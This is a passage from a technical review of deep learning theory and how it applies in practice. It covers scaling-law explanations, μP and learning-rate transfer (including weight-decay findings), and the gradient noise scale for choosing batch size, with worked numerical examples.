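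The theory is harder to test on real language. Michaud and colleagues measured a model-size exponent of 0.083 in Pythia, a family of open language models, so the frequencies of the quanta should fall with a slope of −1.08. They then grouped 10,000 tokens by how similar their gradients were, treating each group as one quantum, and found a slope of −1.24 with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. They counted this as agreement, but a slope of −1.34 is also within the uncertainty and would imply an exponent of 0.34, so the test can't distinguish exponents that differ by a factor of four. On most tokens, the loss also improved gradually as models grew. The theory can explain this if each token depends on many quanta, though the team conceded that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

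The formula for the data exponent is harder to reconcile with measurements. It always gives a value smaller than the model-size exponent, but Kaplan and colleagues measured a larger one. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model predicts the model-size exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes alternative models in which skills depend on each other.

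### Interference between features

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. Models have to represent tens of thousands of tokens, and many more concepts, in a few thousand dimensions. They do this by giving features overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that this overlap makes loss fall as a power law.

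"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" describes a small network trained to compress n features into a layer of width m and then reconstruct them. When the network represented only the most common features, the loss depended on how common the omitted ones were, much as in the quanta model. When it represented all the features, the loss came from interference between them. Many directions packed into m dimensions have an average squared overlap of about 1/m, so the loss was proportional to 1/m. This proportionality held for a wide range of feature frequencies and failed only when a few features were far more common than the others.

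Liu and colleagues then fitted the losses of four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, they calculated 0.88 from the published model-size exponent and how width grew with size. Both are close to 1, and both fits allowed for a constant, so the comparison is fairer than in the earlier tests. But larger models are also deeper, and the fit doesn't separate the effects of width and depth. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the overlap measurements concern the output layer and do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

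Similar curves can come from different causes. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) also studies a model of limited width, but this one predicts each word from only the previous one and uses fixed random representations. The uneven frequencies of words shape its loss curve, and the paper's predictions closely matched experiments on two collections of real text.

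### Deriving the exponent from text

The dimension of language and the frequencies of its skills are hard to measure, so theories that use them are hard to test. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (February 2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues derived the data exponent from two measurable properties of text.

Their idea is that the amount of training text limits how far back a model can usefully look. Tokens far apart are only weakly related, and in a small sample a weak relation looks like chance. For each distance n, the team took every pair of tokens in the vocabulary and compared how often they occur n places apart with how often they would by coincidence. The strongest pattern in the resulting table weakens with distance as n^(−β). An estimate from P tokens of text has a random error of about P^(−1/2), so the pattern is detectable only while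 n^(−β) is larger than this. The greatest usable distance, which the team calls the prediction horizon, is therefore

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The other property is the conditional entropy H_n, which is the loss of a perfect predictor that sees only the previous n tokens. It falls towards a limit H_∞ as the predictor sees more:

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

Now suppose that a model makes nearly perfect use of the tokens within its horizon and none of the tokens beyond it. Its loss is then close to the conditional entropy at n*. Substituting the formula for the horizon gives

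L − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

so the data exponent is α_D = γ/(2β).

The team measured both properties on TinyStories, a set of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. They also trained GPT-2-style models on increasing amounts of each dataset and fitted the exponent directly. The ranges for trained models in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals.

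| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted α_D | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Trained models, 5 smallest data sizes | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Trained models, 8 smallest data sizes | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Trained models, 12 smallest data sizes | 0.149 to 0.175 | not available |

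For TinyStories, the predicted exponent is 0.325 / (2 × 0.88) = 0.185. Ten times more text should extend the horizon 3.7 times and cut the removable loss by about 35 percent. For WikiText, the same increase should extend the horizon 3.4 times and cut the removable loss by about 28 percent. The predictions agree well with the trained models, although the TinyStories exponent falls as the fit includes larger datasets.

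The theory also predicts the loss at each distance separately. When the team multiplied the loss at distance n by n^γ and divided the amount of data by n^(2β), the curves for different distances mostly coincided, as the theory predicts. This is stronger evidence than a single matching exponent, because many curves have to line up using values of γ and β that the team measured separately. One exception, which the team did not explain, was a Llama-style model on TinyStories, whose curves lined up best with β near 0.65, well below the measured 0.88.

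Cagnetta and colleagues describe the prediction as free of fitted parameters, which is true in the sense that they did not adjust γ or β to match the learning curves. But long contexts are too numerous to count, so they estimated the conditional entropy from the losses of well-trained language models. A developer would therefore have to train a good model on the dataset before predicting the exponent. The estimate was about the same for different architectures, which suggests that it reflects the text. The WikiText values are less reliable, because γ comes from the first three points of a curve and β covers only distances up to about 32 tokens, beyond which the correlations decay at a different rate.

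The derivation assumes that data is the only bottleneck and that the model's context window is much longer than its horizon. It also assumes that models learn to use nearby tokens faster than their horizon grows. If they don't, that slower learning sets a smaller exponent. The team found that this last assumption held for distances up to 12 tokens in one type of model, but expects it to fail for shallow networks.

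The test was small. Most of the models had about 98 million parameters, the largest GPT-2-style ones had 600 million, and the horizon reached only a few tens of tokens. Commercial developers train on trillions of tokens with context windows of 100,000 tokens or more. If the trend measured on TinyStories continued, a thousand times more text would make the horizon about 50 times longer, or roughly a thousand tokens. It is not known whether the same mechanism still controls the loss at that scale.

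### What a developer would do differently

A developer who needs the exponent for a new dataset can estimate it by training a few small models and fitting a curve to their losses, which is no more work than measuring γ. Knowing why loss falls as a power law would be more valuable if developers could use that knowledge to get a better exponent.

Bahri and colleagues propose searching for architectures that give the data a lower intrinsic dimension. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting new capabilities from how often they are needed to predict the training text. Liu and colleagues expect that encouraging superposition, perhaps with less weight decay, would let smaller models match larger ones. They suggest that nGPT, an existing architecture that keeps its internal vectors at a fixed length, may already work this way, but this is their interpretation of someone else's result, and they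 did not test their advice on a language model.

Some researchers have used the theories in practical work. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes MIST, a family of chemistry models, with fitted exponents of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data. The team used the regimes of Bahri and colleagues to conclude that data was becoming the main bottleneck. The fitted exponents support the same conclusion without the theory, since the term that falls more slowly eventually dominates. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) goes further by using the quanta model to choose the form of a scaling law for limited text, reasoning that model size and unique data both restrict how many skills a model can learn. The fitted law might in turn influence a training run.

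Choosing training data looks like the best opportunity for theory, because loss falls so slowly with random data under a power law. With an exponent of 0.185, halving the removable loss takes about 42 times as much text. In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues asked whether keeping only the most useful examples could do better. According to *Neural networks* (2023), an overview of the field, they calculated that the error of a perceptron, a very simple network, could fall almost exponentially with the size of the pruned dataset, given a good enough measure of which examples to keep. Error also fell faster than a power law in their experiments with ResNets, a common type of image classifier, on datasets including ImageNet.

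The result depends heavily on having a good measure of which examples to keep. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example and keep the best ones generally fail when they keep 30 percent of the data or less. The selected examples no longer resemble the full dataset, and most of the methods do worse than random selection. The theory predicted the largest gains from heavy pruning, so this is a serious objection to the advice, though not to the calculation, which assumes a good measure.

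Practitioners probably did not get data filtering from this theory. OpenAI used a classifier to filter web text for GPT-3 in 2020, and researchers had already published pruning scores by 2021. Meta chose the data mixture for Llama 3 based on small-scale experiments. Filtering also needs no theory of exponents to justify it, since a model learns little from spam and garbled pages. Filtering can lower the loss at every data size without changing the slope, whereas Sorscher and colleagues were trying to change the slope. Developers publish little about their data, so some may have used the theory without saying so.

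### Fixed exponents and variable coefficients

If the exponents hardly depend on the data, looking for data that improves them may be a mistake. This is the view of Liu and Gore, who argue that current language models share nearly the same exponents and that researchers should study the coefficients instead. Their formula for the loss is

L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the unavoidable loss. The width term comes from superposition. They attribute the depth term to layers that make similar small corrections, so that their errors average out. The data term comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities. As predictions become more confident, softmax makes the gradients shrink in a way that slows learning to a one-third power of training time. A model has about 12m²ℓ parameters, so if width and depth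 grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3), and the loss due to model size falls as N^(−1/3).

This conflicts with Cagnetta and colleagues, who found exponents well below one third that differed between their two datasets. Liu and Gore reply that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 describe early training, before softmax dominates, and that the curve steepens later. Some of the disagreement may again come from constants, because Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the whole loss, while Liu and Gore subtracted L₀ first, which gives a steeper curve.

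The evidence for universal exponents is decent but incomplete. When Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary in four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The original and refitted data exponents for Chinchilla fall on either side of one third. But the Pythia models cover too narrow a range to settle the width and depth exponents, and the Chinchilla fit leaves out the runs with the least training. Liu and Gore present universality as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

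Their formula gives specific advice on model shape and training data. The best ratio of width to depth is c_m/(2c_ℓ), or about 64 for Chinchilla's coefficients, but any ratio from 20 to 180 adds less than 5 percent to the removable loss. The best number of tokens per parameter is (c_D/c_N)³, where c_N combines the width and depth coefficients, so a 10 percent increase in c_D raises it by a third. Nobody can yet derive these coefficients from the data or the architecture.

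## Infinite-width theory and learning rates that transfer between model sizes

Theory has helped practitioners more in choosing learning rates than in predicting the loss. A learning rate that works well on a small model is usually too high for a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers whose hidden layers had between 256 and 8,192 units. With the usual settings, the best learning rate fell about tenfold from the narrowest network to the widest, and the narrowest network's best rate made the widest perform very badly or diverge. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a steeper drop in small Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The best rate fell from 0.003 at width 256 to 0.001 at width 512 and 0.0003 at width 1,024.

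The K2-Horizon team measured the best learning rate at several model sizes and fitted a rule. Another approach, which came out of mathematical work on infinitely wide networks, is to set up the network so that the best rate hardly changes as the network widens. Simon and colleagues list this approach among the practical gains from theory, and *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a blog post by a partly converted skeptic, calls it perhaps the theory's clearest application.

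### Two limits of very wide networks

For each input, a hidden layer computes a list of numbers, called features, that the next layer takes as input. Widening a network requires a parametrization, which is a set of rules for how the starting weights and learning rates change with width. The standard parametrization makes the starting weights smaller in wider layers but uses a single learning rate everywhere. Different parametrizations lead to very different behavior as the width goes to infinity.

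Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied a limit in which each weight moves so little that the features stay as they were at the random start. The output still changes, because a huge number of tiny movements add up. For two inputs x and x′, define

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where f(x) is the network's output and ∇f(x) lists how much that output would change with each weight. K is the neural tangent kernel, and it measures how much a training step on x′ changes the prediction for x. With squared error, one small step on examples xᵢ with correct answers yᵢ changes the prediction by

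Δf(x) = −η Σ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

In an ordinary network, K changes during training. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) summarizes the result that K converges to a fixed kernel as all the hidden layers widen. In that limit, K stays constant as the weights change, so training is a convex problem with no inferior local minima. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) credits this result with reviving research on kernel regression, an older statistical method.

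Real networks learn features, whereas a network in the kernel limit does linear regression on random features, and finite networks often perform better. On Word2Vec, a task of learning representations of words, the kernel limit learns nothing useful. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, called the lack of feature learning a "fatal weakness" of the kernel as a model of real networks.

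A different way of taking the limit avoids this. Suppose a network with one hidden layer sums the contributions of N hidden units. If it divides the sum by √N, each weight moves by only about 1/√N during training, too little to change the features. If it instead divides by N, with the learning rate set to match, each weight moves by an amount that doesn't shrink with N, and the features change. Several groups worked out this second limit around 2018, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

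Yang and Hu extended it to deep networks. They proved that every stable, nontrivial parametrization in a broad family leads either to frozen features or to feature learning. With a fixed learning rate, the standard parametrization's values blow up as the network widens. Under plain gradient descent, shrinking the rate in proportion to width prevents the blow-up but freezes the features. To avoid both problems, Yang and Hu proposed the maximal update parametrization, or μP. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) explains that μP is "maximal" because every layer learns features and any larger scaling would make its values blow up.

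### Deriving the rules for Adam

Most developers of language models train with Adam or with AdamW, which adds weight decay. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η per update, whether its gradient is large or small.

Take one unit in a hidden layer with n inputs, each of size about 1:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

μP demands that h, and the change in h at each update, stay about the same size however large n is. At the start, the weights are random and their signs have nothing to do with the inputs, so the terms partly cancel. A sum of n such terms grows only as √n. The starting weights should therefore have a size of about 1/√n.

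Updates behave differently because the gradient for wⱼ is xⱼ multiplied by a number shared by all the weights into this unit, so the sign of each weight's change follows the sign of its input. The terms Δwⱼxⱼ then all change h in the same direction, and the total change in h is about ηn. η has to shrink as 1/n to keep this change constant as n grows.

The same reasoning gives rules for the other layers. An embedding layer looks up one row of a table for each token and doesn't sum over the width, so its learning rate can stay constant as the width grows. The output layer sums over n features, and training aligns its weights with them, so both its starting weights and its updates should be about 1/n.

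| Part of the network | Size of starting weights | Adam learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | constant | constant |
| Hidden layers | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Output layer | 1/n | 1/n |

For transformers, μP also changes how attention is scaled. Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones by multiplying d pairs of numbers and adding the products. The usual recipe divides the sum by √d, which is right if the numbers in each pair are unrelated. Training makes them related, so μP divides by d.

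Suppose a developer finds that 0.0016 is the best hidden-layer learning rate at width 256 and wants to train a model 16 times wider, at 4,096. μP divides the rate by 16, giving 0.0001, so the change in h per update, ηn, is 0.41 at both widths. With the old rate, it would be 6.6 at the larger width. μP also makes the starting weights 4 times smaller in the hidden layers and 16 times smaller in the output layer, and leaves the embedding rate unchanged. A single global learning rate can't make all these changes, because dividing it by 16 to keep the hidden-layer change at 0.41 would also slow the embeddings 16-fold.

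The original derivation used Tensor Programs, a demanding piece of random-matrix theory. In *Tensor Programs IVb*, Yang and Littwin (2023) later used it to extend both limits to Adam and similar optimizers. In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) remarked that few people understood the principles behind μP and rederived it with elementary algebra. Their condition uses the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For a layer with m inputs and k outputs, the weights and each update to them should have spectral norms proportional to √(k/m).

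None of this quite proves that the best learning rate will transfer. The argument is that the curve of loss against learning rate settles into a fixed shape as the network widens, so the learning rate at its lowest point settles too. But developers build larger models because they reach a lower loss, so transfer is useful to them only if the best learning rate settles long before the loss does. *Tensor Programs V* found that this happens but could not explain why. According to Seo and colleagues, Hayou gave the first formal proof of transfer only in 2026, and it covers networks without nonlinear units.

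### The original transfer tests

The 2022 team tuned settings on small proxy models and copied them to larger ones without further tuning.

| Model | Proxy | Result with μP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 40 million parameters | 4 million | BLEU 35.33 | 35.00, tuning the full model with the same computation |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | loss 1.683 | 1.731, established settings |
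| GPT-3 6.7B, 6.7 billion | 40 million | loss 1.98 | 2.03, original settings |

BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with reference translations. The table gives the median of 25 repeated searches. BERT is an older language model that fills in missing words. When the team copied settings between translation models or between BERT models without μP, training diverged.

GPT-3 6.7B is a smaller version of the main GPT-3 model. Its proxy had a width of 256, compared with 4,096 for the full model, and the search used 7 percent as much compute as the final training run. The resulting model performed about as well as the original GPT-3 model twice its size on the team's evaluations, though it did worse than its own baseline on one test, LAMBADA, when given several worked examples.

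The comparison was flawed because the baseline used a different form of attention from the μP model, which the team discovered only afterwards. The μP model also kept diverging in 16-bit arithmetic, so the team trained it in 32-bit, but didn't have the budget to rerun the baseline that way. Some of the gain probably also came simply from searching for good settings. The test does show that settings from a model 168 times smaller worked well at 6.7 billion parameters, which was the main claim.

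The theory covers only width. The team found by experiment that settings also carried over to different depths, batch sizes and training lengths, provided the proxy was large enough and trained for long enough (for example, a width of at least 256 and at least 5,000 updates). The team did not expect weight decay to transfer, since the right amount of regularization depends on the data as well as the model.

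### Who uses μP

*Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several openly documented language models that used variants of μP, including Cerebras-GPT (2023), MiniCPM (2024), Falcon-H1 (2025) and Cohere's Command A (2025). In these cases, an explanation seems to have changed practice. The theory came first, and a developer who only fitted one learning rate to model size would not have arrived at separate rules for embeddings, hidden layers and attention.

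Falcon-H1 is a weaker example than its place on the list suggests. Seo and colleagues report that its developers tuned 35 separate multipliers for learning rates, weight decay and activations to improve stability and performance, not to transfer a learning rate from small models to large ones.

There is only indirect evidence that the best-known commercial models use μP or similar scaling rules. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest μP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the 2022 paper, which OpenAI staff coauthored. Kosson and colleagues conclude that some of these models likely use similar rules. That is reasonable, but a similar name or a citation doesn't show which rules a team followed.

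NVIDIA did without μP and tuned its Nemotron-H models separately at each size, according to Seo and colleagues.

### What weight decay does

Kosson and colleagues tested whether μP works for the reason its derivation gives. They trained Llama-style models with up to about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and measured relative changes, meaning the size of a change divided by the size of the thing that changes. For one layer,

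relative change in output = (update alignment / weight alignment) × relative change in weights

Alignment measures how closely the weights, or an update to them, point in the same direction as the layer's inputs. μP assumes that alignment is about 1/√n for random weights, where n is the layer's width, and doesn't depend on width for updates. The ratio of update alignment to weight alignment then grows as √n. In a network 16 times wider, this ratio is 4 times larger, so the relative change in the weights should be 4 times smaller. μP achieves this at the start of training by making the updates 16 times smaller and the weights 4 times smaller.

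In the experiments, the ratio depended on width only briefly. It soon fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide networks, and after that μP made the relative updates too small in the wide ones.

The likely reason is batch size. Each token's contribution to an update lines up well with that token's own inputs, but the update also contains contributions from every other token in the batch. Each of these is weaker by a factor of √n, where n is the width, but if the gradients are unrelated, the sum over a batch of B tokens grows as √B. With about a million tokens in a batch and a width of 2,048, the interference would be about 23 times larger than the token's own contribution. Early in training the gradients are strongly related, which is why the assumption holds at first. Infinite-width theory assumes that the width is far larger than the batch.

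Learning rates still transferred in these experiments, and Kosson and colleagues trace this to weight decay. AdamW multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each update, where λ is the weight-decay coefficient. If the updates are roughly random, each one adds about η² to the average squared weight w², while decay removes about 2ηλw². The two balance when w² = η/(2λ), and the relative update is then

η/w = √(2ηλ)

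Once the weights have settled, the learning rate and weight decay matter only through their product. In most software, lowering η for a wider network also lowers this product. With "independent" weight decay, the developer raises λ by the same factor and the product stays the same. In the example of the 16-fold widening, with a weight decay of 0.1 in the narrow model, the formula gives:

| | η | λ | Relative update after settling |
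|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow model | 0.0016 | 0.1 | 1.8% |
| Wide model, standard decay | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| Wide model, independent decay | 0.0001 | 1.6 | 1.8% |

Learning rates transferred well between model sizes with independent weight decay, which cancels μP's scaling after a while, but poorly with standard weight decay, which follows μP's theory throughout training. Several earlier groups had noticed that μP needed independent decay but did not see that this contradicted the theory.

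On this account, μP is useful mostly because it acts as a learning-rate warmup. Compared with a network of the same width and the same product ηλ but no μP scaling, the relative updates start 16 times smaller and catch up as the weights shrink. Kosson and colleagues tested this by replacing μP's scaling with an exponential warmup that started at one sixteenth of the normal learning rate. Learning rates then transferred well, although the warmup sometimes needed tuning and high rates were less stable than with μP. A linear warmup lasting half the run did not work as well. They still consider μP with independent decay a practical choice.

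### Sixteen versions of the same model

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, looked for the part of μP that matters most. They started from a standard parametrization with a single learning rate that fell as 1/n, as the hidden layers require. This left four differences from μP: the embedding learning rate, the initial size of the output weights, the attention scaling, and the learning rate for the normalization layers. Switching each on or off gives 16 versions. They trained GPT-style models of widths 128 to 2,048 for 10,000 updates of about a million tokens each, trying many learning rates and weight-decay values.

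They judged each version by how well a simple formula described its losses, whether a mistake in the learning rate did more or less harm as the model widened, and how much the version raised the loss at very large widths. The standard version was close to μP on the last two measures, but its training was unstable near the best learning rate, and the formula's error was about three times as large as it was for μP.

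Giving the standard version a constant embedding rate removed the instability and matched μP on all three measures. Removing the constant rate from μP brought the instability back. Lowering the embedding rate partway through a μP run raised the final loss by 0.1 to 0.2, with larger increases when the change came earlier. The starting size of the output weights had little effect. Adding the attention scaling to the standard version made transfer more fragile, but so did removing it from μP.

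The derivation of μP calls for a constant learning rate for embeddings, so the theory's recommendation was good on this point. It does not explain why embeddings that learn too slowly make training unstable, and Kalra and Barkeshli found this surprising. They used one random seed per setting, one dataset and models of up to about a billion parameters.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different setups. Kosson and colleagues never lowered the embedding rate as their models widened, so they could not have seen the problem that Kalra and Barkeshli found. Kalra and Barkeshli held ηλ constant in all 16 versions, so they never tried the standard weight decay that had failed for Kosson and colleagues. Both groups conclude that μP's assumptions don't hold in realistic training and that developers can get most of μP's benefit with a simpler change.

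Kalra and Barkeshli disagree with Kosson and colleagues about how much weight decay matters for transfer. Kalra and Barkeshli found that their most stable versions transferred reliably without weight decay, and that adding it was not enough to make the unstable ones do so. Weight decay made the losses more predictable but raised the final loss when the number of updates was fixed. Kosson and colleagues also saw some transfer without weight decay, but less than with independent weight decay. Their runs used about twice as many tokens, which may explain part of the difference, since weight decay takes time to act.

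Neither study settles what to do when training gets longer as models grow. At 20 tokens per parameter, the number of updates rises roughly with the square of the width, so a model 16 times wider gets about 256 times as many. In that setting, Kalra and Barkeshli found that the usual rule of holding ηλ constant made transfer less robust as weight decay increased. Scaling ηλ as 1/n² reduced the shift in the best learning rate but changed the shape of the loss curves, and they did not determine the correct rule.

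### Fitting the learning rate instead

Developers can skip the theory and fit the best learning rate directly. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared this with μP on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters at several learning rates, extrapolated the losses to longer runs, and found that

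best learning rate ∝ N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

for N parameters and D training tokens. Doubling the model lowers the best rate by about 14 percent, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22 percent. If both grow together, the combined exponent is −0.57, not far from the inverse square root of model size that the K2-Horizon team measured on dense models.

They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with the fitted rate and once with settings transferred by μP from a 2-billion-parameter proxy. The fitted rate gave better test scores at both sizes. After a final stage on higher-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5 percent on MMLU with the fitted rate and 42.2 percent with μP. On CMMLU, a similar test in Chinese, the scores were 42.8 percent with the fitted rate and 40.6 percent with μP.

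Zhou and colleagues also searched for separate best learning rates for the embeddings, hidden layers, output layer and router (the part that chooses which experts to use). All four were close to the single global rate, and using them barely changed the loss. This seems to contradict the embedding result, but Kalra and Barkeshli widened their models 16-fold, while Zhou and colleagues' largest model had only about 22 times as many parameters as their smallest, so a single rate was less likely to fail. The architecture may also matter. Zhou and colleagues' models normalize the numbers that go into the attention calculation (QK-Norm), and the values that the 2022 team had seen blow up stayed under control. They blew up again when QK-Norm was removed, so this change in architecture seems to have removed part of the problem that μP was meant to solve.

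The comparison is less decisive than it sounds because the μP recipe combined rules for width, depth, weight decay and training length from several papers, and any of these could have been at fault. Zhou and colleagues write that they changed weight decay in proportion to the learning rate. If they mean this literally, they did the opposite of what Kosson and colleagues recommend, which would have handicapped μP. Fitting a rule also requires sweeps at several model sizes, while μP requires sweeps at only one. But a developer who can run the extra sweeps gets a rule that accounts for the amount of data, which the original μP theory leaves out.

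### Depth and new architectures

Theorists have tried to extend μP to choices it didn't originally cover. For depth, the main proposal is Complete-P, by Dey and colleagues (2025). Each layer of a Transformer adds a correction to a running total, and Complete-P scales each correction inversely with depth, so doubling the depth halves it. Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *GQA-μP* that this contradicts an earlier depth rule from the Tensor Programs series, but that extensive experiments favor the newer rule. They also derive the newer rule themselves.

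Chickering and colleagues also worked out rules for grouped-query attention, which saves memory by having several attention heads share the same keys and values. Llama 3 is among the models that use it. If r heads share each set of keys and values, the learning rate for the key and value weights should be (1 + √r)/2 times the usual hidden-layer rate, or nearly double for r = 8. Learning rates transferred better with this correction, but the team advises caution because the results were noisy.

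Their work also raised doubts about the coordinate check, the standard test of a μP implementation. A developer trains networks of several widths for a few updates and confirms that the activations change by similar amounts in each. With grouped-query attention, ordinary μP passed this check, but the learning rate still failed to transfer. The team recommends checking the weight matrices themselves.

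Seo and colleagues found the reverse in hybrid models, which combine Transformer layers with state-space layers that carry a running summary of the text. State-space layers contain operations that the Tensor Programs theory doesn't cover, and every parametrization the team tried failed the coordinate check. Yet with plain μP, the best learning rate stayed the same at widths 256, 512 and 1,024 in all seven architectures they compared, and at depths from 4 to 32 layers. With rules that other theorists had derived specifically for state-space layers, the best rate drifted as the models widened. Seo and colleagues attribute the stable rate under μP to Adam, which evens out the updates between the two kinds of layer. Most of these runs lasted only 2,000 updates, and the learning rates they tried were about a factor of three apart, so small shifts could have gone unnoticed. For a new architecture,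 a short sweep over learning rates at two or three widths is better evidence of transfer than a derivation or a coordinate check.

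## Gradient noise and the choice of batch size

Learning-rate rules such as μP do not determine the batch size, the number of examples used in each update. Batch size largely determines how many chips a developer can use at once, because each chip calculates the gradient on its own share of the batch and the chips then average their results. If doubling the batch halves the number of updates needed, training on twice as many chips takes half as long and uses no more computation.

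This works only up to a point, after which doubling the batch size again saves few updates and mostly uses up data. That point varies widely between tasks. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, noted that teams had trained image classifiers with batches of up to 64,000 images, while OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2 used batches of over a million time steps. Researchers mostly found the limit by trial and error, and for years used much smaller batches than necessary on some standard tasks.

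### Linear and square-root rules

A larger batch usually needs a larger learning rate. In June 2017, Goyal and colleagues at Facebook reported training a classifier on the ImageNet photographs in an hour, with batches of about 8,000 images. They used the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by k when the batch is k times larger. The informal argument is that k small steps in nearly the same direction add up to one step k times as long.

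A fuller explanation came that October, when Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, treated training as a stochastic differential equation. This kind of equation describes something that drifts in one direction while random noise jostles it. Suppose the true gradient is G and the gradients of single examples vary around it with variance V. After t updates with learning rate η and batch size B, the weights have drifted by about ηtG, and the noise has added a variance of about

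η²tV/B = (ηt) × (η/B) × V

If a developer multiplies both B and η by four and makes a quarter as many updates, ηt and η/B stay the same, so the drift and the noise do too. Smith and Le were mainly interested in whether the noise from small batches helps networks generalize. Practitioners were already using the linear rule before this explanation appeared.

Adam needs a different rule because it divides each gradient by its recent size. When noise dominates, that size is about √(V/B), so a larger batch already makes Adam's steps larger relative to the true gradient, by a factor of √B. The learning rate therefore needs to grow only by the remaining factor of √B. For a batch four times larger, the developer doubles the learning rate.

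Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, derived this square-root rule rigorously and tested it on vision and language models. Hoffer and colleagues had already proposed the rule in 2017, and McCandlish and colleagues had measured exponents between 0.5 and 1 for Adam and a similar optimizer, RMSProp. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) later derived a family of possible scaling rules and treated one as relevant to experiments because it agrees with the square-root rule.

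Still, the derivation has influenced at least one developer. When the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) began enlarging batches partway through training its OLMo language models, it chose the square root rule over the linear rule, and *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cites Malladi's analysis as the reason. Ai2 changes only the learning rate, though, while the full rule also changes the constants that control Adam's running averages.

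### The gradient noise scale

Neither rule gives the batch size at which the benefit runs out. McCandlish and colleagues derived an estimate from the noise in the gradient. The simplest version assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction, with curvature h. The gradient from a batch of B examples has an expected squared length of |G|² + V/B, where V is now the variance summed over all the weights. One update therefore changes the loss by, on average,

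−η|G|² + ½hη²(|G|² + V/B)

The first term is the progress from moving downhill, and the second is the part that curvature takes back, which is larger when the gradient is noisy. The learning rate that lowers the loss most is

η = η_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = V/|G|²

and with that rate the loss falls by

Δ = Δ_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

B_noise is the gradient noise scale, the variance of the gradient divided by its squared length. For batches much smaller than B_noise, the best learning rate and the progress per update both grow in proportion to the batch size, as in the linear rule. For much larger batches, both level off. When the batch size equals B_noise, each update makes half the greatest possible progress.

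The cost of a whole training run follows from this if the noise scale stays constant. The number of updates, S, is inversely proportional to the progress each one makes, and the number of examples, E, is B times S:

S = S_min (1 + B_noise/B)

E = E_min (1 + B/B_noise)

Multiplying the two excesses gives the trade-off curve

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the number of updates training would need with an enormous batch, and E_min is the number of examples it would need with a tiny one. McCandlish and colleagues defined the critical batch size as E_min/S_min and found it by fitting this curve to complete training runs. At that size, training takes twice the minimum number of both updates and examples. The theory predicts that the critical batch size equals the noise scale.

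### An example with numbers

Measuring the noise scale costs almost nothing, because chips training in parallel already calculate gradients for two batch sizes: their own share and the whole batch. Suppose eight chips process 125,000 tokens each. The squared length of a single chip's gradient averages 9 (in arbitrary units), and that of the combined gradient averages 2. Then

|G|² + V/125,000 = 9

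|G|² + V/1,000,000 = 2

Subtracting one from the other gives V = 1,000,000, so |G|² = 1 and the noise scale is 1 million tokens. If a tiny batch would reach the target loss with 100 billion tokens, the minimum number of updates is 100,000, and the curve gives:

| Batch size (tokens) | Updates | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 500,000 | 125 billion |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 200 billion |
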